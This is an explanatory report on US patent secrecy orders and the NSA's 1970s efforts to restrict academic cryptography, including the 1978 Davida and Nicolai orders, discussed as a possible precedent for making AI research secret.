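# Patent secrecy orders and the 1970s controls on cryptography as a precedent for AI research

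## How private research can become secret in the United States

Under a patent secrecy order, the United States Commissioner for Patents forbids an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application and withholds the patent while the order lasts. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 authorizes these orders, even for inventions made without public money. Between 1977 and 1981, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, and some of its staff tried to restrain university research on cryptography, the study of secret writing. They used secrecy orders, export law, research grants and voluntary review of papers before publication. This history bears on whether the government could use the same tools to make civilian research on artificial intelligence secret.

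### Why officials cannot simply classify a private discovery

Classified information is information that an official has marked secret under rules set by the president. The official picks one of three levels, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether disclosure would likely cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Congress has mostly left classification to presidents. They govern it almost entirely by executive order, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can rewrite it. Truman, Eisenhower, Nixon and Carter each issued their own order on classification.

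The version in force in late 2026 is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). In August, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, confirmed in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that this order still defines the rules. ISOO announced no replacement in its notices up to early November.

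Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify it. The information must be something that "is owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the federal government. It must fall into one of eight categories. The official must also reasonably expect its disclosure to cause damage, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

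The condition about ownership and control is the main protection against classification for a university mathematician working without federal money. The eight categories include cryptology by name, along with scientific and technological matters that relate to national security. The ban on classifying basic scientific research covers only research "not clearly related to the national security", and a codebreaking agency could argue that a strong new cipher is clearly related to it.

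President Carter's June 1978 order on classification, issued during the cryptography dispute, barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research until the government acquired a "proprietary interest" in it. The exception was research that built on classified information to which the researcher already had access. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations and the fullest official record of the dispute, quotes the provision. The committee liked the principle but asked the president to replace "proprietary interest" with "property interest", the term in the Invention Secrecy Act. It thought Carter's looser wording gave the government an easy standard of ownership and so made private ideas easier to classify. The order also left the Invention Secrecy Act untouched, so officials could still impose a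 secrecy order on an idea they could not classify.

### The legal routes to secrecy

Five routes lead around the limit on classification:

- Contracts and grants. People who take government money accept conditions with it. Under the 2009 order, a contractor or grantee who produces something that he believes needs classification must protect it and send it promptly to the agency concerned, which has 30 days to decide.
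- The Atomic Energy Act. In 1946 Congress created a category of nuclear information, Restricted Data, that is secret from the moment it exists, even if its author is an academic with no part in any federal program. The phrase for this in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) is "born classified".
- Export law. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technical data as well as goods, and officials have applied them to papers at open scientific meetings inside the United States.
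- Patent secrecy orders, which the Commissioner issues when the head of a government agency believes that disclosure would harm national security.
- A court injunction, in which a judge forbids a particular publication.

An injunction of this kind is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. American courts allow prior restraints only in narrow circumstances because the First Amendment to the Constitution protects freedom of speech. A secrecy order also stops speech in advance, as does a rule that a scientist must get an export license before giving a paper, but in both cases an official decides without needing a judge's approval first. Both have therefore raised constitutional doubts.

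In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers looked for court rulings on government control of privately produced information and found very little. They thought the atomic energy rules were perhaps the closest analogy to controls on cryptography, but they could find no First Amendment challenge to those rules either. The National Research Council recounted that in 1979 a court applied the atomic energy rules and issued a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on publicly available sources. The injunction ended after a newspaper published similar information.

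What can the government do about a private person's discovery if no statute covers it? A subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations put a version of this question to the Justice Department in 1980, asking how the government comes to own a "proprietary interest" in someone else's idea. H. Miles Foy, the department's witness, thought that ownership was the wrong place to look. The real problem, in his view, was when the government may prevent or punish the spread of defense information that private people hold, and his answer went down in steps:

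1. Under a properly drafted criminal statute, the government may forbid a disclosure if the danger is great enough to justify the ban.
2. Without a statute, it may in rare circumstances obtain an injunction against a disclosure that would gravely endanger the national defense.
3. Without a grave danger, it may in some circumstances still hold a person to an agreement or a special relationship with the government.
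4. Against a stranger, with neither a statute nor an extraordinary danger to rely on, it "may have no remedy at all".

This was one government lawyer's testimony, which no court has to follow, and the word "may" makes it tentative. But it came from the department that would have had to bring the lawsuits, which had little reason to understate its own powers. Foy declined to say whether the Invention Secrecy Act was constitutional, and noted that nobody had ever been prosecuted under the section that makes disclosure a crime.

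The first step on Foy's list barely applied to cryptography. In *Cryptology Goes Public*, the journalist and historian of codes David Kahn (1979) pointed out that Congress had passed laws in 1933 and 1950 that made revealing official cryptologic secrets punishable by fines and jail. Those laws protected only the government's own codes, so they did not cover a cipher that a professor had invented himself.

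### What a patent exposes

The position changes once the professor applies for a patent. The government grants an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and in exchange the inventor discloses how it works. When the right expires, anyone may use the invention. Keeping an application secret therefore defeats one of the patent system's two purposes, public disclosure, and the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that invention secrecy conflicts with the principles of patent law.

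The armed services care about patent applications because of this same disclosure. In 1950 a Navy lawyer explained this to Congress using a copper-based paint that the Navy had developed during the Second World War. The paint let ships stay at sea for 18 months instead of six, with almost no loss of speed. He said that someone given a barrel of it could not analyze and copy it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application for it would still deserve a secrecy order, because the application "is a book which tells the complete story".

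An inventor outside the government had two choices, and the committee disliked both. He could publish without patent protection, or he could apply for a patent and risk what the committee called confiscation. Publishing was the obvious choice for someone who wanted the idea to circulate and did not care about royalties, as is true of most academics most of the time. It was also unclear how much cryptography could be patented. In 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers doubted that an inventor could patent a cryptographic algorithm, as distinct from a machine that runs one.

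### Ciphers, keys and the National Security Agency

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into one that outsiders cannot read, and back again. Its users must protect the key, a string of letters or digits that determines how the method scrambles a particular message, but the method itself need not be secret. Two banks with the same cipher machine cannot read each other's messages if each has set its own key.

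The one-time pad is a strictly unbreakable cipher. It uses a fresh random letter of key for every letter sent, and Kahn noted that the hot line between Moscow and Washington relied on it. It is impractical for most purposes because delivering that much key safely is as hard as delivering the messages. Ordinary ciphers reuse a short key and depend on the number of keys that a codebreaker would have to try. A key of *n* binary digits, or bits, has 2ⁿ possible values, so doubling its length squares the number of trials. There are about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible 56-bit keys and about 5 × 10³³ possible 112-bit keys. This growth favors the codemaker and is why faster computers have not made all ciphers readable.

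In the ciphers described so far, the sender and the receiver use the same key, which they must share before they can write to each other in secret. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University, among them Martin Hellman, found a way to avoid this step. In public-key cryptography, each user has a pair of mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. To write to a stranger, the sender looks up the stranger's public key and encrypts the message with it. Only the matching private key, which its owner never shares, can decrypt the message. The keys also work in reverse. If the owner applies the private key to a message, anyone can use the public key to check that the message came from the owner, so the keys can be used to create a signature that nobody else can forge. Kahn considered public-key cryptography the most revolutionary idea in the field since the Renaissance.

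The NSA intercepts and reads foreign messages, and it also protects the messages of the United States government. When a good cipher becomes widely available, it can help with one job and hinder the other, because it makes American communications safer and foreign ones harder to read.

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data, and in 1977, with advice from the NSA, it adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The standard's key had 56 bits, where IBM's original had 128. Critics suspected that the NSA had deliberately weakened the cipher or hidden a trapdoor in it. Reviews in Congress found no improper pressure. The National Research Council later judged that the shorter key did weaken the cipher, while other changes that the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened it against a then little-known form of attack.

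### Why cryptography moved outside the government

Until the 1970s, advanced cryptography in the United States was largely confined to the NSA. The commercial market was small, and according to Kahn, the only people outside the agency who studied the subject were a few hundred hobbyists who solved puzzles with pencil and paper.

Computers gave civilians a reason to encrypt their data. A thief has to enter a room to steal a paper file, but can copy an electronic one from a distant terminal or by tapping the line that carries it. Banks saw the problem early because their cash machines, which held about $20,000 each on average, took instructions over wires from a central computer. Anyone who could imitate those instructions could empty a machine. IBM devised the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect this traffic.

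Telephone calls could also be intercepted. From 1950 the telephone companies sent more and more long-distance conversations by microwave, through relay towers about 25 miles apart, and an eavesdropper could pick up the signal from five to ten miles away. A 1977 study for the White House estimated that the equipment cost around $60,000. Finding one person's calls among thousands had been difficult, but a computer could now do it by matching the dialed number against a list. A presidential commission reported in 1975 that communist countries could record thousands of private American calls this way. In February 1979 the White House responded with a program to protect domestic communications, part of which went to a new Commerce Department office with 20 experts and $2 million a year. Kahn believed that no government had given the public advice on codes and ciphers before. One part of the executive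 branch was therefore urging companies to encrypt while the NSA worried about who was studying encryption.

The demand drew in scientists at companies and universities, and public-key cryptography, which was elegant as well as useful, attracted first-rate mathematicians. In 1979 Kahn described a new, informal network of researchers doing serious mathematical work on ciphers outside the government. The House committee and others came to call this work public cryptography.

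The NSA feared that open discussion of codebreaking might prompt foreign governments to change their ciphers, which would cut off intelligence. It also feared that academics might unknowingly discover and publish principles that American ciphers used. Kahn thought the agency exaggerated the first danger. Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. After two NSA employees defected to Moscow in 1960 and named countries whose codes the agency could read, several of those countries went on using the same codes. Kahn conceded that more cautious governments replaced their systems on mere suspicion.

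## How a patent secrecy order works

Congress first let the government keep private inventions secret during the First World War. An act of October 1917 allowed the Commissioner of Patents, in wartime only, to withhold a patent until the war ended if he thought publishing it might help the enemy or harm the country's defense. An inventor who obeyed could later sue for compensation if he had offered the invention to the government and eventually received his patent.

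In July 1940, with Europe at war and the United States still at peace, Congress removed the requirement that the country be at war before the Commissioner could withhold a patent. He could now withhold one for as long as "in his opinion the national interest requires". A 1941 amendment made it a crime to knowingly violate an order and barred inventors from applying for patents abroad without a license. In 1942 Congress extended the Commissioner's authority for the rest of the war.

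The House Committee on Government Operations used military records in the National Archives to reconstruct how officials exercised this power. In 1940 the Army and Navy formed a joint board to advise the Commissioner of Patents. In October 1941 he complained that the board was recommending too few orders, mainly because its members worried about later compensation claims. He wanted secrecy whenever an expert had the slightest doubt, and this became official policy once the country entered the war. The number of orders in force rose from 727 in December 1941 to 8,293 at the end of 1944. They covered radar, torpedoes, synthetic rubber, and nylon, which was used in parachutes. After the war the Secretary of Commerce wrote that most of the inventions still under orders had commercial as well as military uses. The Commissioner lifted 6,575 orders on November 30, 1945, and 799 remained at the end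 of the year.

The wartime law would lapse when the war formally ended, and by 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was close. The Defense Department had wanted a permanent law for years and had marked it "Urgent" after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Its patent adviser, Ray Harris, told a House subcommittee that "the inventions with which you fight the next war are made during peacetime". The American Patent Law Association accepted the principle, but its witness, Paul Rose, called a peacetime secrecy order "a drastic thing" and wanted each one to expire after a year unless an agency reexamined it. M. O. Hayes, who had chaired the Navy section of the wartime board, said this was unworkable because 3,000 orders were in force and overloaded engineers would have to review ten every working day. Congress kept the one-year limit but suspended it during national emergencies, such as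 the one President Truman had declared in December 1950.

The House passed the bill without debate, the Senate took no recorded vote, and Truman signed it on February 1, 1952. The 1951 report on the bill gave the same reason as Harris but did not say which inventions that reason covered. Representative Edwin Willis, who supported the bill, had pointed out at the hearing that it would apply to ship paint as well as atomic weapons. The House Committee on Government Operations later found that Congress had never set down a rationale for invention secrecy in peacetime, which is slightly unfair given the 1951 report.

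### Screening and referral

The act now takes up eight sections of federal patent law. The first, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, sets a procedure that depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, meaning that it owns all or part of it. If it does, the agency with that interest can ask for an order directly whenever disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security. Otherwise, the application goes through a longer process, and any resulting order is called a John Doe order, after the armed services' nickname for private inventors.

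The longer route starts at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), where examiners with security clearances screen the applications. The current rules, *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Licenses to Export* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also apply to provisional applications, which inventors file to secure a filing date before they submit a full application.

The screeners work from the field-of-interest list, in which the defense agencies set out the technologies that concern them. The 1950 edition had 14 pages and 19 subject groups. A revision that December described cryptography in detail, including secret inks and enciphered telephone calls, a quarter of a century before universities took up the subject. *Invention Secrecy*, an online archive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), includes the January 1971 edition and a redacted edition from May 2009. FAS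 (2018) noted that the government had not released the criteria then in use, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which technologies draw attention today.

If the Commissioner thinks that disclosing a private invention "might" be detrimental to national security, he must let the defense agencies inspect the application. These are the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense (which includes the NSA), and any other agency that Congress or the president has designated. President Eisenhower added the Justice Department in 1953, Congress added NASA in 1958, and the Department of Homeland Security joined the list in 2003. Everyone who reads the application must sign a dated acknowledgment. Willis thought the process was an odd way to keep a secret, because more people would see the application than if nobody had tried to protect it.

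### Why the Commissioner cannot refuse

The standard is higher at the next step. An agency must believe that disclosure "would be" detrimental and tell the Commissioner so. He must then comply, because under the statute he "shall order" the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. The House Committee on Government Operations said that the Patent Office "waits table" for the agencies. The Office can try to talk an agency out of a request by pointing out that someone has already published the invention, but it can do little else.

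The statute calls for the opinion of the agency's head, but by 1980 the Defense Department had delegated that judgment far down its ranks. A technical reviewer in one of the armed services was likely to make the decision that bound the Commissioner. The committee asked the department to send a witness from the Office of the Secretary of Defense to explain the system, but none came.

In fiscal 1979, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and referred 4,829 of them, or 4.5 percent, to the defense agencies. It issued 243 secrecy orders, about one for every 20 referrals and one for every 440 applications. Of the applications placed under these orders, 200 had arrived already marked as classified, generally because government employees or contractors had filed them.

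That leaves 43 orders on unmarked applications, or about one for every 2,500 applications filed. The number of John Doe orders was probably lower, because some unmarked applications may still have come from contractors. If all 200 marked applications were among the referrals, military reviewers read more than 4,600 unmarked ones and restricted fewer than one in a hundred.

### What counts as a property interest

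The act does not define "property interest." At the 1951 hearing Roland Anderson, head of the patent branch at the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the term included a nonexclusive right the government acquired by contract. The subcommittee's lawyer promised that the report on the bill would explain. The report said that partial ownership counted, for example where the inventor kept the foreign rights, but it did not answer Anderson's question. The House Committee on Government Operations found the point still unsettled 29 years later.

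If a National Science Foundation grant to a university scientist gives the foundation a property interest in an invention, the lower standard, "might", applies, but only the foundation may ask for an order. The committee concluded that the Patent Office had misapplied the act by sending such applications to the defense agencies as well. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), applications are not sent to those agencies if the invention was made abroad or if a defense agency has the property interest. This exception does not cover inventions in which a civilian agency has the interest, which suggests that the practice the committee criticized could continue.

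### The three types of order

Secrecy orders differ a good deal in severity. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types:

- The first type is a form of export control. It allows the widest use of the technical data that is compatible with preventing an unlawful export, and permits the inventor to seek patents in certain countries.
- The second type covers applications that contain classified information, which the applicant must handle like any other classified material.
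- The third type, the general secrecy order, covers cases that the other two do not fit, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department.

A private inventor who has never handled classified information would presumably receive the first or the third. The two differ greatly. FAS describes the mildest orders as simple export bans that still let the inventor disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes.

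Counts of secrecy orders can therefore overstate how many people the government has silenced. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data, lists 318 new orders from fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2023, 210 of them of the export-control type. The mix changed in fiscal 2024, when 145 of 356 new orders were of the export-control type, 94 covered classified information, 102 were general orders from the Defense Department, six came from other agencies and nine concerned applications of foreign origin. The United States has agreements on secret patent applications with many of its allies.

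### What happens to the application

The Patent Office continues to examine an application under a secrecy order, but once it is ready to grant a patent, it withholds the patent until the order ends. In September 1979, 2,604 applications had reached this stage. Since November 2000, an order has also prevented the office from publishing the application, which it would otherwise often do before granting a patent. If the examiner rejects the application, the inventor must file an appeal to keep the application pending, but the office will not normally hear the appeal until the order ends.

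In rare cases an agency can have the application sealed, so that even examiners with security clearances cannot read it. The Defense Department had two applications under seal in 1980. The act requires a "proper showing" to seal an application, but the department's witnesses could not explain what an agency had to show.

An order lasts one year. The Commissioner must renew it for another year if the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the act sets no limit on the number of renewals. The totals in FAS's table imply that agencies renew almost every order, so an inventor can't count on an order ending after a year. From fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2024 the government rescinded 81 orders while about 6,000 were in force, or roughly three in a thousand each year. This low rate does not prove that the reviews are careless, since many orders protect military technology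 that the government paid for.

### Petitions and appeals

An inventor who objects must first petition the USPTO to rescind the order. Its manual for examiners requires him to set out any facts that make the order futile, with full details of earlier publications, and to identify any related government contract. The USPTO then forwards the petition to the defense agency that sought the order, and that agency decides whether to rescind it. The inventor can also ask for permission to disclose the invention to particular people.

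If the petition fails, the applicant has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The act gives a right of appeal but doesn't mention a petition. The original 1951 bill sent appeals to the agency that requested the order, but Congress removed that provision. The House Committee on Government Operations objected that the Patent Office had restored much the same step by regulation.

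Few inventors have used either remedy. Between 1958 and 1980, three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and in each case the order was lifted before the Secretary ruled. In 2025 the USPTO estimated that it would receive five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 a year to disclose an invention or modify an order.

The committee's records show that William Butement and two colleagues petitioned in June 1949 to lift a secrecy order on their American patent application. They had a strong case because corresponding patents had already appeared in other countries. The armed services' patent board favored lifting the order by eight votes to one, but the Army's Ordnance Department refused to agree, and the order lasted until January 1959. In 1980, any one of the Army, Navy and Air Force could request a secrecy order, but the board still required all three to approve lifting it.

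### Whom an order binds

An applicant who willfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Commissioner may also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the applicant loses the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention, including compensation. The Commissioner may do the same if the inventor's successors, legal representatives or anyone else with a shared legal interest in the invention discloses it. An order can also name people other than the applicant. One of the 1978 cryptography orders went to a graduate student, his professor and the foundation that had applied for the patent.

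Under the regulations, a secrecy order applies to the subject matter of an application. The Patent Office told Congress in 1980 that an order remains in force even if the applicant abandons the application. The House Committee on Government Operations thought this raised serious questions of due process. An order also extends to other applications containing any significant part of the same subject matter, according to BlueIron IP's *Patent Law FAQ*, a patent firm's summary of the examiners' manual.

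The act gives the Commissioner power over inventions in patent applications, and he notifies the applicant of an order. Another researcher who makes the same discovery independently and has never applied for a patent receives no notice. He cannot willfully violate an order he has never heard of, so the criminal penalty should not apply to him if he publishes. If he files his own application, the screeners are likely to recognize the subject, and he may receive his own order.

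This is a serious weakness if several people are working on the same problem. The committee quoted the historian Alfred Price on radar, which engineers in several countries developed independently at about the same time. An American secrecy order could keep one inventor quiet, but it could not stop a foreign laboratory from revealing the same idea, or another American one from simply publishing it.

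### Filing abroad

In February 1941 an unsigned memorandum in the military records warned that inventors could evade the secrecy law by applying for a patent abroad before an order reached them. That August, Congress began requiring a license for foreign filing. Under the 1951 act, an inventor must obtain a license or wait six months after filing in the United States before applying elsewhere. The U.S. Code chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* bars inventors who file abroad without a required license from receiving an American patent.

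Most applicants need not ask separately for a license to file abroad, because the Patent Office treats every application as a request for one. Some companies petition for a fast license because they want to file abroad sooner, or before they file in the United States. In 2025 the Patent Office expected 6,948 petitions a year for a fast license from people with no corresponding American application. It also expected 144 petitions a year for retroactive licenses from people who had mistakenly filed abroad without permission.

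The six-month wait gives the defense agencies time to act, but screening delays use up part of it. In January 1980, about 27,000 applications were waiting for security screening, a backlog of 64 working days, or about half the six months. While a secrecy order lasts, the USPTO will not forward an inventor's international application, which begins the process of seeking patents in many countries at once, to the International Bureau.

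### National emergencies and the one-year limit

The one-year limit that Congress debated in 1951 had almost no effect for the next 27 years. Under the act, an order in effect or issued during a national emergency declared by the president lasts until six months after the emergency ends, and one in effect or issued during a war lasts until a year after hostilities cease. The lawyer for the House subcommittee said at the time that Congress could reexamine the emergency provision "at some later date". Truman's emergency proclamation of December 1950 stayed in force long after the Korean War, which kept the secrecy orders in force too.

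Agencies had no duty to reconsider an order during those years, and some orders stayed in force after they were no longer needed. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application remained until February 1975. The Patent Office also reported that three applications from the 1930s had been under orders since 1947, and by 1980 the NSA was the agency requesting those orders.

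The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended Truman's emergency in September 1978, and the extra six months ran out in March 1979. Agencies had to decide in those six months which orders they still needed, and they renewed 3,300. The total had stayed above 4,100 for the previous two decades, so the required review appears to have ended many orders.

A new emergency might suspend the limit again. The provision is still in the U.S. Code, and its wording covers any national emergency the president declares. But the National Emergencies Act requires a president who declares an emergency to specify which statutory powers he intends to use, so a declaration about foreign sanctions that never mentions patents would probably not be enough. One could argue, however, that the patent provision lengthens orders automatically and so isn't a power the president has to specify.

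Practice since 1979 supports the narrower reading. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have kept it in force. If any emergency were enough to suspend the one-year limit on secrecy orders, the limit would have disappeared again within eight months. But the House Committee on Government Operations described 1980 as the first full calendar year in which neither war nor emergency had prolonged secrecy orders, and in November 2025 the USPTO still described orders as lasting one year unless an agency renewed them. An ordinary emergency declaration today would therefore probably leave the one-year limit in place. A president who expressly invoked the patent provision would have a much better argument for suspending it.

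### How many orders are in force

After the 1979 review, the number of orders in force fell to about 3,500, apparently the lowest since the summer of 1951. *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* (Aftergood, 2007) reported 5,002. The total has risen every year since 2020. The table gives the latest Patent Office data from FAS, for fiscal years ending on September 30.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
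|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The total for 2023 slightly exceeded the 6,149 orders in force at the end of 1958, the highest postwar figure in the 1980 House report. New orders then nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy requested 168 of them and the Air Force 113. None was a John Doe order, so private inventors do not account for the increase. The NSA requested two in 2024 and only nine of the 1,195 new orders from 2015 through 2024, according to the table and the earlier edition of FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

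In a recorded talk, *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) said that 6,543 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal 2025 and that 18 new John Doe orders were issued that year. The total is plausible, since it implies a net increase of 72 over the year. But the Patent Office data that FAS has published end with fiscal 2024, so Hansen's talk is the only source for both numbers.

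Secrecy orders have become rarer relative to patent applications. The USPTO received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before, its director testified (Squires, 2026). The 2024 rate was therefore about one order per 1,300 applications, compared with one per 440 in 1979, even though 2024 was an exceptionally busy year for secrecy orders. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) put the number lower, at about 50 orders a year, which fits 2020 and 2021 better than 2024. It also quoted Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner, as saying that only a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees worked on invention secrecy.

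The number of new John Doe orders varies widely from year to year. There were 53 in fiscal 2007, 15 in 2015 and 43 in 2018, when they made up half of all new orders.

### The missing First Amendment ruling

In the 40 years to July 1980, the armed services' patent board and its predecessor requested 41,432 secrecy orders. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate or whether the act complied with the First Amendment.

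Later accounts report no ruling either. In 2007 Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for FAS, wrote that nobody had successfully challenged John Doe orders in court. FAS (2013) considered such orders particularly vulnerable as prior restraints, but added that nobody seemed to have brought a case on that ground. In 2018 FAS still called them "constitutionally suspect". For the 2010s, its archive lists one lawsuit over a secrecy order. Two inventors sought compensation from the Air Force in 2014 and settled in 2015.

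The lack of a ruling is weak evidence that the act is constitutional. Most orders go to government employees and contractors, who have little reason to sue. A private inventor would have to pay for a long case against the government while the order restricted what he could say about his invention. The government can also end a dispute by lifting the order before anyone rules on it, as it did in all three appeals that reached the Commerce Department before 1980.

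## The Davida and Nicolai secrecy orders of 1978

In April 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two cryptography inventions from outside the agency. George Davida, an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device for computers. Carl Nicolai and his partners had built a cheap voice scrambler in a Seattle garage. The inventors objected, and newspapers took up both stories. The Patent Office had lifted both orders by mid-October, and no judge ever ruled on either one.

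### Davida's cipher device

Davida specialized in computer security and had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research. One result was a device to protect computers from unauthorized users. As was normal at the university, he signed the patent rights over to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which applied for a patent in October 1977.

The device generated the key for a stream cipher, which encrypts a message one bit at a time. The sender adds each bit of the message to a bit of a second sequence, the key stream, without carrying, so 1 + 1 makes 0.

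| Bit | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Key stream | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Encrypted message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The receiver adds the same key stream, 0110, to the encrypted message, 1101, and gets 1011 back, because adding the same bit twice cancels it out. If the key stream were random and never reused, this would be a one-time pad, which requires delivering a key as long as the message. A key-stream generator avoids that difficulty by producing a long sequence from a short key that both sides already hold.

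Many generators start from a circuit called a linear feedback shift register, a row of cells that each hold one bit. At each step, the bits move along one place, the bit at the end becomes the next bit of the key stream, and the circuit fills the vacant cell with the sum of certain earlier bits. In a register with four cells, each new bit might be the sum of the bits three and four places before it. If the register starts with 1000, it produces 100010011010111 and then repeats. A register with *n* cells can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 bits before it repeats, so one with 40 cells can produce more than a trillion.

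This circuit is weak because it only adds. An eavesdropper who can guess part of a message, such as a standard greeting, can add the guess to the intercepted text and recover that part of the key stream. In the example above, 1011 + 1101 gives 0110. With 2*n* bits in a row from a register of *n* cells, or eight bits for the four-cell register, the eavesdropper can solve a set of linear equations for the rule and predict every later bit. Designers defend against this by making the bits depend on each other in ways more complicated than addition. Davida's generator combined a shift register with a nonlinear feedback circuit.

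### What the order required

The secrecy order arrived on April 21, 1978, and applied to the foundation, Davida and one of his graduate students. Frank Cassell, then an assistant chancellor of the university, told a Senate subcommittee that the order did not explain why national security was involved, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal. The House Committee on Government Operations later reprinted his testimony. The order also did not name the NSA, because the Patent Office's standard form left out the requesting agency until April 1980.

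In July 1978 Howard Bremer, the foundation's patent counsel and president of the Society of University Patent Administrators, sent a colleague a copy of the order, writing on the society's letterhead. The order barred the recipients from disclosing the invention to anyone who did not already know of it. An accompanying permit let them tell government officials with an official interest in the subject, and the smallest necessary number of people "of known loyalty and discretion" who were helping to develop or make the invention for the government. The permit was little use to a university that hoped to license the device to private companies.

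The order also covered people who had already seen the work. Davida had to tell them promptly about the order and the penalties for disclosure, unless they were foreign nationals or lived abroad. In that case he had to conceal the order from them and report their names and addresses to the Commissioner of Patents, along with the date they had learned of the invention and what they had learned.

Davida told Congress in 1980 that he had to report the names of the people to whom he had sent his technical report, and he mentioned no exception for Americans. The printed order required this only for foreign recipients, though officials may have asked him for more.

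Davida could not have complied fully with either version. The departmental secretary may have sent the report to anyone who requested it, and he had put some of the material in a proposal to the NSF, so he did not know who had read it. He disliked the idea of involving colleagues by naming them. He also feared that he would have to prove he had not leaked the report himself, and could go to prison if he failed. He said that no one can keep secrets at a university. He had first heard about the order by telephone, while several students waiting to see him listened to his side of the conversation.

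The NSA also may not have been entitled to ask for this order. The patent that Davida's application eventually produced, No. 4,202,051, states that the government has rights in the invention under an NSF grant. If those rights were a property interest, only the NSF could request secrecy; otherwise, the NSA had to meet the higher standard for private inventions, that disclosure "would be" detrimental. Every recipient got the same standard form, which stated only that disclosure "might be" detrimental, so Davida could not have learned from it which test the agency had applied.

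### How Davida's order ended

The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote at once to the director of the NSF for help. Before the director could reply, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story and the *New York Times* picked it up. Within days papers across the country were carrying it, and journalists in Canada and Britain had become interested. On June 15, 55 days after the order arrived, Davida received a one-paragraph notice that the Patent Office had rescinded it. The notice was another standard form and had no space for a reason.

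The order came at a bad time for the NSA. That same month, the staff of the Senate's intelligence committee published the results of an inquiry into complaints from academic cryptographers. The staff found "no direct or indirect Government harassment of scientists" who worked on computer security.

The NSA gave way quickly. Bremer thought that the university's administration had "apparently" got the order lifted through its own contacts, after the agency that had asked for secrecy reconsidered. The foundation never filed a petition, though Davida had a good argument for one. Bremer wrote that inventors most often get an order lifted by showing that the material is no longer secret, and Davida's report had already circulated.

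Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA in July 1977, gave a compatible explanation when he testified in 1980. He called the order a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that "had clearly already been passed by", made when "a middle level employee could say no". By his account, the order was a subordinate's mistake, and the agency dropped it once somebody senior looked at the facts. The earlier circulation of the report gave the NSA a respectable reason to retreat. The chancellor and the newspapers probably brought the order to senior officials' attention, because nothing in the procedure would have done so before the order came up for renewal. The national emergency then in force had suspended even the renewal requirement.

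Baum wanted more than his own professor's release. In a letter to the NSF that *Science* quoted in July, he asked for minimal guarantees of due process for anyone facing a secrecy order, and said the government should have to prove that national security required one. Cassell asked the Senate subcommittee whether the executive branch should be able to stop a citizen from speaking or publishing without involving the courts. Congress did not make the legal changes the two men sought, and the provisions on issuing an order still work as they did in 1978.

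### The Phasorphone

Nicolai's invention began with a 1960 article in *Analog*, in which Alfred Pfanstiehl suggested that a new way of transmitting radio signals could keep them private. Nicolai persuaded some friends to help him turn the idea into a product, and they worked on it in the evenings and at weekends with their own money. Their device, the Phasorphone, scrambled speech on citizens band and marine radio, and they could adapt it for telephones.

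An ordinary radio station transmits on a fixed frequency, so anyone who knows the frequency can tune in. A spread-spectrum transmitter varies its signal in a rapid, random-looking pattern, which spreads the signal thinly over a wide range of frequencies. A receiver that generates the same pattern exactly in step can reverse the changes, but any other receiver picks up something like noise.

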